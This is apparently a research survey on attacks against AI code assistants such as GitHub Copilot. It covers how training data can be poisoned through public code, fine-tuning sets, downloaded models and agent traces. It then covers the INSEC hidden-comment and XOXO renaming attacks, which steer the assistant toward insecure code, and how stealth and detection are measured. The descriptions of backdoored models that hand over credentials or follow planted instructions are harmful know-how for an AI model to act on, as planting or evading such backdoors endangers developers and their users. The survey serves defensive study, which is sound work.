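An attacker who uses public code needs to control only her own accounts and repositories, but she has to get enough files through the vendor's selection. If she needs 250 files in the training set and the vendor keeps 5% of what she publishes (an invented figure), she has to publish 5,000. But the vendor may not select each file independently. A minimum number of stars could exclude all her repositories at once, and a filter for near-identical files would weaken an attack like Aghakhani and colleagues' plain one, which made sixteen copies of each of ten files.

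The cost of publishing poisoned code is unlikely to stop an attacker. According to IEEE Spectrum, researchers at ETH Zurich, Google, Nvidia and Robust Intelligence calculated that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections for 60 dollars in 2022. That is about 40,000 images in the collection of 400 million. Those collections were easier to poison than code in one respect, because they were lists of web links and whoever took over a lapsed site could change the image behind its link, whereas a vendor's stored copy of a repository doesn't change when the original does.

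Reading random samples is a weak defence at this scale. The largest training set used by Souly and colleagues would hold about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would then have to recognise it. That is easy if the document contains gibberish, but hard if it is a file that sets up a cipher badly, because it looks like thousands of others.

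Vendors can select sources more strictly or scan every file automatically. GitHub may do both, but it hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate how many of an attacker's files would remain in the training data.

### Entry through a customer's fine-tuning data

Some companies fine-tune a model on their own code. To poison that data, an attacker needs access to the company's repositories, to a dataset it downloads or to a contractor who prepares its examples. Someone who can change the repositories could insert the weakness directly, so poisoning would help her mainly if she wanted the weakness to spread to later projects under other people's names. Poisoning is more useful to an attacker who works through a contractor or a public dataset. Souly and colleagues note that contractors often supply fine-tuning data, though few studies have examined how practical it would be to infiltrate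 them.

The small size of these datasets helps the defender. If 100 of 4,000 traces are poisoned, someone who reads 50 at random has a 72% chance of seeing at least one. Adding clean data helps much less, as the experiment with up to 100,000 clean examples showed.

The company that hosts the model may screen the data too. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data despite a moderation system. Such systems screen for harmful content, and working code that uses a weak cipher hardly looks harmful. The damage is limited to one customer, though, because that customer's fine-tuned model doesn't replace the one others use.

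### Entry through a downloaded model

An attacker doesn't have to get files past a vendor if she fine-tunes a public model and publishes the altered copy, but she does have to persuade someone to install it. Commercial tools can run such copies. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) notes that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, accepts models from other sources, including fine-tuned ones from the public repository Hugging Face.

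Several demonstrations suggest that altering a model takes little data or computing power. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model trained to add a malicious script to web pages, using fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery altered a Qwen model with a public dataset and a rented graphics card. When the team ran the model through Codex CLI, it handed over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The same article describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting behaviour by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights, in the part that recent models use to recall facts.

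*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, warns that a model can behave perfectly on every prompt a customer tries but behave differently when it encounters a trigger she didn't think to test.

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and AI Red Team (a group that attacks AI systems to find their faults) warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and altered checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can lead to remote code execution through coding agents. An agent that runs an attacker's commands gives the attacker access at once, whereas an insecure suggestion has to reach a released product first. The warning still matters for Copilot's customers because someone with the same kind of access to downloaded models' weights or post-training data could train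 a model to run an attacker's commands or to suggest insecure code.

The main safeguard is to check where the model file came from. Microsoft and Nvidia advise customers to compare its cryptographic signature with the original publisher's before they test how the model behaves. Security writers disagree about how much this solves. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from Paxton-Fear's employer Semgrep, stresses that nobody can examine a model's weights and work out everything it will do. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that an altered copy has a different digital fingerprint, so customers who insist on the original release are safe from it. It adds that the provider of a closed model can replace the weights without anyone outside noticing.

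The reply is right that a signature can protect against altered copies, but it can't help if the publisher trained on poisoned files, because the customer then receives the same faulty model that the publisher signed. GitHub, which offers Moonshot's public Kimi models in Copilot, could avoid altered copies by taking the weights directly from Moonshot. It would still depend on Moonshot's choice of training data, just as it depends on the choices of the closed models' developers.

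### Entry through the vendor's own pipeline

An employee who can change the training data can poison it without going through public repositories. Researchers at Anthropic studied an insider who poisons the fine-tuning data of a classifier, a model that screens text for harmful content. They assumed that developers would test the finished model and read random training examples, so the insider would want to use as few poisoned examples as possible. Reviewing every example or requiring a colleague to approve each change to the data could catch the insider, but the researchers left those measures for later work.

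Outsiders may also be able to poison the training data if the vendor trains on records of what its agents do. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a web page and in the output of a software tool. A large "teacher" agent followed the instructions, and records of its actions were then used to train a smaller model, so the attacker never had to touch the dataset. When the same hidden text appeared later, the smaller model followed it in 100% of tool-use tasks and about 92% of browsing tasks, up from 17% and 41% before this training.

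The browsing traces had to pass two checks by other language models, which labelled them and scored their quality, but 1,242 poisoned examples still ended up among 54,000. The best of four off-the-shelf safety filters recognised 69.3% of the poisoned examples. Removing those would have left more than 370, and an earlier attack began to have an effect at 225.

Some of Copilot's smaller models also learned from synthetic examples, but this attack would be possible against them only if the teacher agents read material that outsiders can change. An isolated environment with fixed copies of every page and package would stop most outsiders from changing what the agents read, though someone might have altered those pages before the vendor copied them.

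An attacker could also poison the model through user feedback, as *LLM Hypnosis* describes. She needs only accounts, but she can't control how GitHub selects, combines or weights the feedback. Of the four entry points, I think the vendor's own pipeline gives an insider the best chance of harming Copilot customers in general, while public code gives everyone else the best chance. A downloaded model is much easier to poison, but it reaches only those who install it.

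### The record of real incidents

In July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. This statement doesn't cover closed models, whose weights and training data outsiders can't examine.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. If, say, one in ten successful attacks would have come to light by now, hearing of none would reduce the odds that a particular assistant carries a planted payload by only a tenth. A poisoned suggestion leaves few obvious signs, and a company that found an ECB call would probably fix it without looking for the training file that caused it.

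PoisonGPT was a demonstration in which an altered model spread false information and looked like the original on a public site. AISLE cites it when writing that hidden behaviour in models "has already happened in the wild", but PoisonGPT didn't alter a commercial code assistant, so it isn't a confirmed case of one being poisoned.

Two other incidents involved the software around a model and did not change what the model had learned. According to VentureBeat, researchers at Phantom Labs found a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that they could exploit through the name of a branch, a separate line of development within a repository. OpenAI had fixed it by February 2026. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. Users downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in roughly 40 minutes.

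## Steering a commercial assistant through the code it reads

Academic researchers, like other outsiders, can't retrain the model behind GitHub Copilot. To study data poisoning, they have to poison a substitute, usually a smaller public model, and argue that the commercial one would react in much the same way. Context manipulation can be tested on Copilot itself. A researcher with an ordinary subscription can change what Copilot reads, count the insecure suggestions and compare them with those for an unchanged request. The most direct evidence about commercial assistants therefore comes from attacks that don't alter the model's training.

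### What goes into a request

In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recorded what seven assistants sent over the network during coding tasks. All seven sent text from the file the developer was editing. Six also sent text from other files in the project, and two of those, Copilot and Cody, sent text from other projects. Most of this extra text came from open files and earlier chat messages.

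Developers seldom see the request an assistant puts together, because this happens in the background. For inline suggestions, it may happen each time someone adds code or a comment. None of the seven assistants let developers view, limit or log the gathered text, or find out which text had gone into a particular suggestion. Štorek and colleagues attribute this mainly to the delay and storage that such features would add. Developers could add files by hand but could not remove files that the assistant had chosen. Copilot's content exclusions now give customers some control, but customers are unlikely to exclude a file they have no reason to suspect.

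Showing developers the whole request might not help much either, because checking it every time would use up the time the assistant saves. The model also receives the request as a single task, with nothing to mark which parts came from the developer and which from a stranger.

### INSEC, a comment added to every request

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, describes an attack named INSEC. The attacker prepares a short comment and adds it to every request on its way to the model. The comment never appears in the file on the developer's screen. To prepare it, the attacker only has to send the model requests and read the answers, as any customer can, and needs no access to the weights, the training data or the probabilities that the model computes.

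INSEC requires the attacker to control the victim's requests, which is a lot to assume. The researchers showed that a Visual Studio Code plug-in can gain this control by altering the installed Copilot extension, but they didn't try it on real developers. A malicious plug-in can already run any command the developer can, so INSEC would mainly help an attacker who wants a lasting weakness that looks like the developer's own mistake.

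The tests covered 16 weakness types, each in one of five languages (counting C and C++ as one). For each type, the researchers collected twelve unfinished programs, using eight to prepare and tune the comment and keeping four for the final test. Each model therefore generated 100 suggestions for each of 64 test programs. The researchers checked the suggestions with CodeQL, using only the rules for the weakness in question. They reviewed 50 of its findings by hand and confirmed 49.

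According to the paper's summary, INSEC raised the rate of insecure code by more than 50%, meaning percentage points. Copilot's rate rose 51 points, from 16% to 67%, which is about four times the original rate. The other commercial target was GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, then OpenAI's most capable model for completing text through its API (the service through which other programs use its models). Its rate rose 55 points, from 17.1% to 72.5%.

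The rates behind these averages vary widely by weakness. In CodeLlama-7B, a public model, the rate rose from 0% to 63% for broken cryptography, the category that includes ECB; from 14% to 88% for path traversal, the fault in the Flask example; and only from 6% to 10% for miscalculated buffer sizes in C and C++. An attacker who needs a particular weakness can't count on the average rate, but she can test in advance how well the attack works for that weakness.

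Each comment was meant for a single weakness type. The attack still worked well when the team combined the comments for four types in one request to GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. With all sixteen, the model wrote insecure code almost twice as often as it did without an attack, though the longer text also reduced the code's correctness.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* measures functional correctness by removing one line from each solution to a set of short programming exercises and asking the models to fill it in. According to its results chart, Copilot's first attempts under attack passed the tests 96% as often as they did without the attack. The figure was 101% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, essentially no change, and 78% for the public model StarCoder-3B.

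Larger models from the same family seem to be less affected by the comment when security isn't involved. Under attack, the three sizes of StarCoder2 kept 84%, 88% and 93% of their usual correctness, from smallest to largest, but their rates of insecure code rose with size from 62% to 73%. The researchers worry that more capable models will be more vulnerable still. Three sizes of one public model are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which have had much more training of other kinds.

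The evidence on correctness is also incomplete. The exercises involve no security decisions, and nobody ran the code for the 64 security-related programs. So the study shows that Copilot kept writing working code on the exercises, which would help keep a developer from growing suspicious, but it doesn't measure how often suggestions were both insecure and working. The insecure suggestions probably worked in most cases, because the researchers chose tasks that either a secure or an insecure line could complete.

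### XOXO, a new name for a variable

Štorek and colleagues consider an attacker who works on the same project as the victim and has permission to commit changes, but doesn't touch the victim's computer. She renames a variable or function throughout the code without changing the program's behaviour. The tests still pass, and the change looks like tidying up to a reviewer. When the victim next updates his copy of the project, his assistant may read the renamed code and suggest something different.

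An attacker with permission to commit could add an insecure line herself, but the project's history would record her as its author. In an XOXO attack, she commits only a harmless change, and the history later records the victim as the author of the insecure code.

The researchers demonstrated this with Copilot on a polling website written in Django, a Python web framework. The victim wanted a page for searching the questions. Copilot at first suggested Django's own search functions, which make the visitor's text safe before it reaches the database. When the researchers shortened the name of one global variable, Copilot instead suggested code that was vulnerable to SQL injection. It did this consistently over several sessions, and also when the variable was in an imported file. Restoring the old name brought back the secure suggestion. GitHub's filter for insecure suggestions, introduced in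 2023, didn't stop the attack.

The variable was a setting for raw database queries, so the project already contained a hint of the unsafe method before the renaming. This one demonstration on one project shows that a change of name can lead Copilot to make an insecure suggestion, but not how often that happens.

The researchers measured these rates on models outside Copilot. Each prompt imitated an assistant's request, giving three existing functions and then describing a new one to write. The researchers changed names in these prompts and took the Python tasks from CWEval, Peng and colleagues' benchmark, which tests function and security together. They counted a success when a model that had solved a task properly now wrote code that passed the functional tests but failed a security test. An attacker wants this combination, which INSEC's tests didn't check for.

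| Model | Success rate on CWEval |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 28% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and 33B | 67% each |

The average over eight models was 52%, but the samples are tiny. Judging by the models' scores before the attack, GPT-4.1 had solved 12 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10, so the rates in the table represent six successes against GPT-4.1 and four against Claude. The paper's summary gives a higher average, 75.72%, but that figure also covers ordinary bugs and mistakes in judging other people's code. On one set of exercises, the attack made Claude 3.5 Sonnet fail 98% of the tasks it had previously solved, where failing any test counted as failing the task. A developer would probably discard much of that code.

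In one successful case, the researchers renamed a parameter in a function that writes temporary files. GPT-4.1 then wrote an unrelated check on where a website may redirect its visitors, and the check could accept an attacker's address that ended with the trusted site's name.

A 50% success rate sounds as if every second renaming worked, but it means that for half of the tasks the researchers found at least one that did. They needed many attempts, on average more than 4,000 queries per task for each of the two commercial models. If each renaming has an independent chance $q$ of tipping the model, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

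$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $n = 4{,}000$, a chance of one in 5,800 per renaming gives a success rate of about 50%. This is only a rough guide, because real renamings are not independent. The researchers also knew the whole prompt, including the request for the new function. A colleague planning an attack could guess what the victim will work on next, perhaps from the project's list of planned features, but she wouldn't know the exact wording of the request or which other files would be open.

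Pearce and colleagues had seen the security of Copilot's code vary with the author's name in a file, though chance could explain much of the difference. XOXO searches for irrelevant details that affect the model's output. Its results suggest that such details exist for many tasks, but they may be rare, and a victim's ordinary editing could easily undo their effect.

### Compared with poisoned training data

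| | INSEC | XOXO | Data poisoning through public code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control of the victim's requests | Permission to commit to the victim's project | An account that can publish code |
| Reach | Developers with the altered extension | People whose assistant reads the renamed code | Potentially every customer of the model |
| Duration | Until someone removes or replaces the extension | Until the code or the model changes | Until later training or a new model removes the effect |
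| Cost | At most 5.80 dollars in model fees per weakness type on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | Over 4,000 queries per task on the two commercial models | Little to publish; unknown for a success against a commercial assistant |
| Traces | A modified extension on the victim's computer | A commit under the attacker's name | Planted files, which customers can't inspect in the training data |

An attacker who manipulates the context can first test her attack on the product her victim uses. If one comment or name fails, she can try another, so she knows roughly what to expect before she acts. An outsider who plants training files has to wait for the vendor's next model, and if the attack fails, she may never learn why. Context manipulation is the better choice for an attacker who is targeting a particular company and already has access. Data poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who has no such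 access and doesn't care who the victim is.

Changes of model affect the two routes differently. Comments prepared for StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate of insecure code from 22% to 55% and 59% respectively, while comments prepared for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself raised it to 73%. (These figures come from the development tasks, so the starting rate differs slightly from the one above.) Some of the effect evidently carries over between models, but GitHub replaces Copilot's models every few months, so an attacker would have to keep checking that the comments still work. Planted files, by contrast, may remain in training data that the vendor reuses for its next model.

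Context manipulation is also easier to investigate, if somebody suspects it. An investigator can restore the old variable name, repeat the request and see whether the suggestion changes, as the XOXO researchers did. But this requires the same model and roughly the same surrounding text, and the assistants they surveyed kept no record of either for the user. By the time anyone finds the weakness, the vendor may have withdrawn the model.

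The success rates of INSEC and XOXO can't be used to estimate how often data poisoning would succeed. In the two-number model from the fourth section, $a$ sets the probability of the insecure choice in ordinary files and $b$ sets how much the attacker's mark adds. Data poisoning changes these numbers, whereas an attacker who manipulates context leaves them unchanged and looks for a mark whose $b$ is already large. Averaged over very different tasks, Copilot's rise from 16% to 67% multiplied the odds of insecure code by about 11, which corresponds to a $b$ of 2.4. In the fifth section's invented example of a targeted attack, training raised $b$ to 12.

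The results support one assumption behind data poisoning. Commercial models can write both the secure and the insecure version of the same code, and a small feature of the input can determine which one they write. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* partly attributes INSEC's success to the models having learned from plenty of vulnerable code and being good at following comments. But a poisoned model has to learn its trigger from the attacker's files. Neither study shows whether such files would get through a vendor's selection of training data, or whether the model would still respond to the trigger after the later stages of training.

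INSEC also makes it harder to infer poisoning from a bias that depends on one exact, arbitrary phrase. Most of its comments were hard for a person to understand, yet they worked on models that nobody is known to have poisoned. Anyone who searches an ordinary model hard enough can apparently find such a phrase. A phrase is stronger evidence of poisoning if it was in the victim's own files before anyone searched for it.

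### How vendors responded, and what might help

The INSEC researchers told the models' developers about the attack 45 days before publishing it, but their paper doesn't mention a reply. Štorek and colleagues reported their Django example to GitHub, which had dealt with it by the time they submitted their 2025 paper. They don't describe the fix, which may have covered only that example. If so, other renamings could still work.

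Both sets of results are now old. INSEC's tests used the Copilot extension of June 2024, and GPT-4.1 left Copilot in June 2026. Two 2026 studies from the third section, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* and the one by Spira and colleagues, confirm that the files an assistant reads still affect how securely it acts. Neither gives a current success rate for attacks that use a hidden comment or a renamed variable.

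A vendor could watch for customers who send thousands of similar requests while preparing an attack. Copilot's usage limits in 2024 didn't prevent this, and an attacker could do some of the work on a public model that no vendor monitors. Asking for secure code helps a little. In INSEC's tests, adding a sentence that did so lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate of insecure code from 76% to 62%, still far above the 22% without an attack. Deleting all comments from a request would remove the one INSEC inserts, but the models then solved about 10% fewer exercises. Replacing descriptive names with neutral ones should interfere with XOXO but reduce performance similarly, since models rely on names to understand code.

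The researchers also tried a filter that rejects requests with high perplexity. With the threshold that worked best on the development tasks, the filter caught more than 89% of the manipulated requests. It also rejected so many harmless ones that the share of exercises solved fell to less than 30% of its usual level. When the researchers raised the threshold until every harmless request got through, the filter caught none of the manipulated requests.

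## What stealth means and how it is measured

Whether the perplexity filter caught INSEC's requests depended on its threshold, so calling the attack stealthy means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the defender is willing to reject. Stealth also depends on what the observer can see. The filter processed the whole request, including the attacker's comment, while a developer would have seen only the returned suggestion.

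Stealth is therefore the chance that a manipulation escapes a named observer who uses a named check at a stated false-alarm rate. Writing $\alpha$ for the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{stealth} = P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{manipulation}), \qquad \alpha = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no manipulation}).$$

Measuring stealth requires both the rate of missed attacks and the rate of false alarms, because a check can bring either one to zero by flagging everything or nothing. INSEC's stealth against the filter was below 0.11 at the strict threshold, but false alarms there made the assistant nearly useless. At the threshold that let every harmless request through, its stealth was 1.

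### Five observers

| Observer | What is visible | What counts as detection | What a false alarm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curator | The training files | Removing the poisoned files, or enough of them to stop the attack | Discarding a harmless file |
| Model tester | The finished model's answers to any request she sends, and sometimes its weights | Concluding that the model has a planted bias | Rejecting a clean model |
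| Output scanner | The suggested code, perhaps with the program around it | Flagging the insecure line | Flagging a secure line |
| Developer | The suggestion and the project she is working on | Refusing or repairing the code because it is insecure | Refusing secure code because it looks insecure |
| Investigator after an incident | A reported suggestion and the request behind it, plus the training files if she works for the vendor | Finding the files that caused the suggestion | Blaming a harmless file |

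The data curator can stop an attack before it reaches any customer. She has every poisoned file, but doesn't know which ones they are or what behaviour the attacker wants. Recognising poisoned files is separate from stopping the attack, and Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, using small models that summarise code in English. They planted examples that taught the models to give a fixed false summary when a trigger was present. They then applied a filter called spectral signatures, which discards the examples that stand out most in a model's internal representation of the data, and retrained the models on the rest.

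The share of poisoned examples that the filter removed was a poor predictor of whether the attack still worked. The rank correlation between the two was 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and it was close to zero when 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. This makes sense if an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples, since a filter can remove most of them and still leave enough.

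Le and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people recognised only 4.45% of the poisoned examples in one attack. Those people were reading training data, so the figure can't be applied to developers, who see a suggestion in their own project and never see the training files behind it.

The model tester has the opposite problem to the curator's. She can send the model any request, and one that contains the trigger will probably produce the payload, but she doesn't know what the trigger is. Even if she can show that a model writes more insecure code than its predecessor, she may not be able to show that anyone tampered with it.

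An output scanner is usually a static analyser that a company runs on suggestions or finished changes. It scans code from the victim's own projects, where the trigger occurs, so it has a chance to catch every payload the assistant produces there. But it examines only the code, so an alarm about ECB doesn't show whether someone deliberately trained the model to suggest it or the model learned it from old tutorials.

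A curator checking training data and a scanner checking a model's suggestions can get different results from the same kind of tool. *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes TrojanPuzzle, an attack whose poisoned examples passed the static analysis tested. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the CodeBreaker attack, both the poisoned examples and the resulting suggestions passed the automated checks tested.

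A scanner may also need the surrounding program. Rubel and colleagues ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on 2,800 training files that openly contained the unsafe Flask call. It flagged only 1,120, because its rule flags the call only when a visitor's input can reach it. The same line of code can therefore be safe in one program and exploitable in another, and a scanner that receives only that line cannot distinguish the two cases.

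A developer knows what her program is for, but may look at a suggestion for only a few seconds. Studies of developers, covered in the next section, have to separate detection from other reasons for rejecting code. A developer who rejects a payload because it is too long has stopped the attack without detecting it, and a shorter version may still get through.

Stealth also depends on how many developers see the payload. Suppose each has a 1% chance of recognising it as insecure. If 200 developers judge it independently, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. An attack that any one developer would almost certainly miss can therefore still be likely to draw a complaint, although the vendor may not act on a single report.

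The investigator has the advantage of knowing what to look for. Gao and colleagues built a tracing tool, CodeTracer, for an investigator who works for the vendor and has a user's report of a bad suggestion. Against the eight attacks in their main tests, it missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. The tool needs the request, the suggestion and all the fine-tuning data. The researchers also assumed that users report honestly and that the model was clean before fine-tuning. An investigator at a customer's company usually has none of the training data, so she may be unable to trace an attack that the vendor could trace easily.

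### Two meanings of a false positive rate

Papers do not all define the false positive rate the same way. Gao and colleagues divide the number of clean files their tool flags by the number of all clean files. Le and colleagues divide that number by the number of all flagged files.

In one of the CodeTracer experiments, 20 of 80,020 files were poisoned. The tool found nearly all of them and wrongly flagged 40 clean files. By the first definition, the rate is 40 in 80,000, or 0.05%, which the researchers round to 0.00. By the second, it is about 40 in 60, or 67%. A vendor could therefore delete every flagged file and lose very few clean ones, but an investigator who accused the contributor of each flagged file would be wrong about two times in three.

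Overall accuracy is even less helpful when poisoned files are so rare. A tool that labeled every file clean would be right about 80,000 of the 80,020 files, with 99.98% accuracy and no false alarms, but it would miss every poisoned file. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare methods mainly by the share of poisoned files each method misses. Many of the older tracing methods they tested missed more than 80% of the poisoned files despite near-perfect accuracy.

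The same arithmetic applies to testing whole models. If one model in a thousand is poisoned, and a test catches 90% of poisoned models but also flags 1% of clean ones, then about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. A vendor who treated each alarm as proof of an attack would soon stop trusting the test.

### An unchanged benchmark and a silent scanner

Many experiments on poisoning compare the poisoned model with a clean one on a standard benchmark. Close scores do little to establish that the attack is stealthy, as figures from Rubel and colleagues show. The researchers are fairly careful on this point and treat an unchanged score as something the attacker needs.

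The smallest clean model solved 5.5% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and its poisoned versions solved between 5.1% and 5.4%. All of these models had an average perplexity of 3.52 on ordinary code. Yet in one poisoned model, 5% of completions in Flask files were insecure without the trigger and 66% were insecure with it.

HumanEval could hardly have revealed this, because its problems contain neither the trigger nor a choice between the two Flask functions. A benchmark without the trigger flags a model poisoned this way about as often as it flags a clean one, which is its false-alarm rate $\alpha$. The attack's stealth against that benchmark is therefore about $1-\alpha$, however crude the attack is. Aghakhani and colleagues' undisguised baseline attack also left HumanEval scores about where they were, so unchanged scores can't be evidence that a more sophisticated attack is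 well hidden.

An unchanged score rules out visible damage to the model from poisoning. But scores described as unchanged may still have shifted measurably. Le and colleagues call the effect of poisoning on ordinary test data negligible because scores moved by less than 10%, although all nine poisoned models differed significantly from the clean one (p ≤ 0.007 in every case). A tester could have detected the change but couldn't have inferred tampering from it, because retraining on clean data can also shift the scores.

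Poisoned test data can make a poisoned model score higher than a clean one. When Le and colleagues tested the models on data poisoned at the same rate as the training data, scores usually rose, because the poisoned test examples listed the attacker's false summary as the right answer. The clean model scored 17.7, while models with 10% poisoning scored about 26. A developer who splits one contaminated collection into training and test sets may therefore prefer the poisoned model.

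A clean result from one scanner is equally weak evidence. When Rubel and colleagues ran Semgrep on the disguised versions of their poisoned files, it flagged none of the files for five of the seven weaknesses. For the other two, the only alarms came from unrelated code already in the files. A scanner can also report nothing because it lacks a rule for the weakness, and the team had to write its own rules for five weaknesses.

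Spectral signatures, a different check, caught many of the poisoned files that Semgrep missed in the same attacks. Discarding the 2% of the training data that looked most unusual removed between 56% and 66% of the poisoned files in nine of ten experiments. Between 18% and 30% of the discarded files were clean, or roughly 0.4% to 0.6% of all clean files, a loss many vendors might accept.

It is less clear whether this would have stopped the attack. A filter that removes 56% of the poisoned files from a set that is 2% poisoned leaves it just under 1% poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, one of the attacks still produced the insecure Flask call in 64% of completions, compared with 66% at 2%. The poisoned files that the filter misses may affect the model less than the ones it removes, but the team didn't retrain the model on them to find out.

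The same attack can appear invisible to a filter or nearly harmless, depending on the filter's settings. In one scenario with 5% of the data poisoned, Le and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the settings most researchers use, but only 4.29% of the time with the best settings the team found.

However, this comparison makes the defence look better than it would be in practice. The researchers chose the best of 28 settings after seeing which one worked, while a curator would have to choose in advance, and the settings that worked well at a 1% poisoning rate usually worked badly at 5% and 10%. The alternatives also discarded 10% or 15% of the data in this scenario, where the usual rule would discard 7.5%, so some of the improvement may come from discarding more data. In another scenario, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time even with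 the best settings. The experiments used summarisation models, so we can't tell from these percentages how well the filter would work for a code assistant.

### Three shifts and the tests that would find them

A model tester's chance of detecting a manipulation depends largely on how often her test reaches the situation in which the attacker changed the model's behavior. Three examples with invented rates show how much this matters.

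In the first, a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 requests and raises the rate of insecure suggestions there from 5% to 90%. If $q$ is the share of requests with the trigger, the overall rate rises by

$$q(p_1 - p_0) = 0.0001 \times (0.90 - 0.05) = 0.000085,$$

which is 0.0085 percentage points. Suppose the tester sends 10,000 ordinary requests and the model normally gives insecure code in 30% of its answers. The standard error, which measures how far the result typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

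$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0046,$$

or about 0.46 percentage points. That is 54 times the effect she is looking for. She expects about 3,000 insecure answers, give or take 46, and the attack adds less than one. There is a 37% chance that her test doesn't contain the trigger at all. To find the difference reliably by comparing overall rates, she would need about 460 million requests per model.

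The effect is still large for the people it reaches. If customers sent 100 million requests, 10,000 would contain the trigger, and the assistant would give about 8,500 more insecure suggestions than before it was poisoned. A tester who knew the trigger could detect the poisoning with ten requests, because a poisoned model would give about nine insecure answers and a clean one would probably give none or one.

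In the second example, the attacker makes the model slightly worse everywhere, raising the insecure rate from 30% to 33%. The tester wants a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a shift of this size. The number of requests she needs for each of the two models is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.33 \times 0.67\,]}{(0.33 - 0.30)^2} \approx 3{,}800.$$

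The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. A vendor could collect the required sample, but it is larger than the samples in some well-known studies. With 1,689 programs per model, the number Pearce and colleagues collected from Copilot in 2021, the chance of detecting the shift would be just under one half.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the tester asks for 25 answers to each task, and answers to the same task have a correlation of only 0.1, she needs about 3.4 times as many answers, or nearly 13,000 per model. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce this number, because task difficulty would then affect both results alike.

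A tester who found the shift still wouldn't know what caused it. Vendors change their models often, and three percentage points is a small difference between versions. In a study of 32 models by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the best models from different developers differed by up to 15 points in how often they wrote working but insecure code. So an attacker who caused a general decline might escape blame even if a careful tester measured it.

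The third example is close to what happened in Schuster and colleagues' poisoned GPT-2. In one coding situation, the insecure rate rises from 4% to 100%. The tester sends three different unfinished files from that situation and gets three insecure answers. If the answers are independent, the chance of this with the clean model is

$$0.04^3 = 0.000064,$$

or about 1 in 16,000. The files need to differ, because a model that always picks its most probable answer will repeat itself when it gets the same request again. The ordinary rate matters too. If the clean model gave insecure code 60% of the time in this situation, three insecure answers in a row would be unremarkable, with a probability of 22%.

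A handful of requests is enough only if someone tests that situation. Checking 200 situations with three files each takes 600 requests, which would find an untargeted attack on any of them. A targeted attack also depends on a mark in the victim's files. Testing each situation with 10,000 plausible marks would take 6 million requests, and the right mark might not be on the list. A customer has an advantage over the vendor because she can test the assistant on her own company's files, which include the mark even if she doesn't know what it is.

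### What can give poisoning away

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can also look for side effects of the training that planted it.

An unusually high probability for an insecure suggestion may be a sign of poisoning. In the basicRAT case study, poisoning raised the probability of ECB from a few per cent to nearly 100%. A model deserves a closer look if it assigns a probability near 100% to an insecure choice where programmers differ and the rest of the file gives no reason for that choice. An ordinary model can assign an equally high probability if nearly all its training code contains the same mistake, so the probability should be compared with those from other models in the same situation.

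This sign is absent when the tester's request lacks the trigger. For example, the model poisoned to target basicRAT was less likely than the clean model to suggest ECB in other projects. The sign can also be weak when the trigger is present. After data poisoning, GPT-2 usually ranked the low iteration count first but did not give it a high probability. Many customers see only the assistant's text and not its probabilities, but they can estimate the probability of an answer by sending the same request many times if the assistant chooses among its answers at random.

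Memorised training examples are another possible sign of poisoning. A model trained on many copies of the same passage may be able to reproduce it. If it reproduces a file that contains both an odd comment and an insecure call, a tester can investigate further, and some scanners for poisoned models, discussed in a later section, use this behaviour. The plain attack on CodeGen seems likely to leave such traces because it used many copies of the same few files. Memorisation alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because models also memorise licence texts and popular programs.

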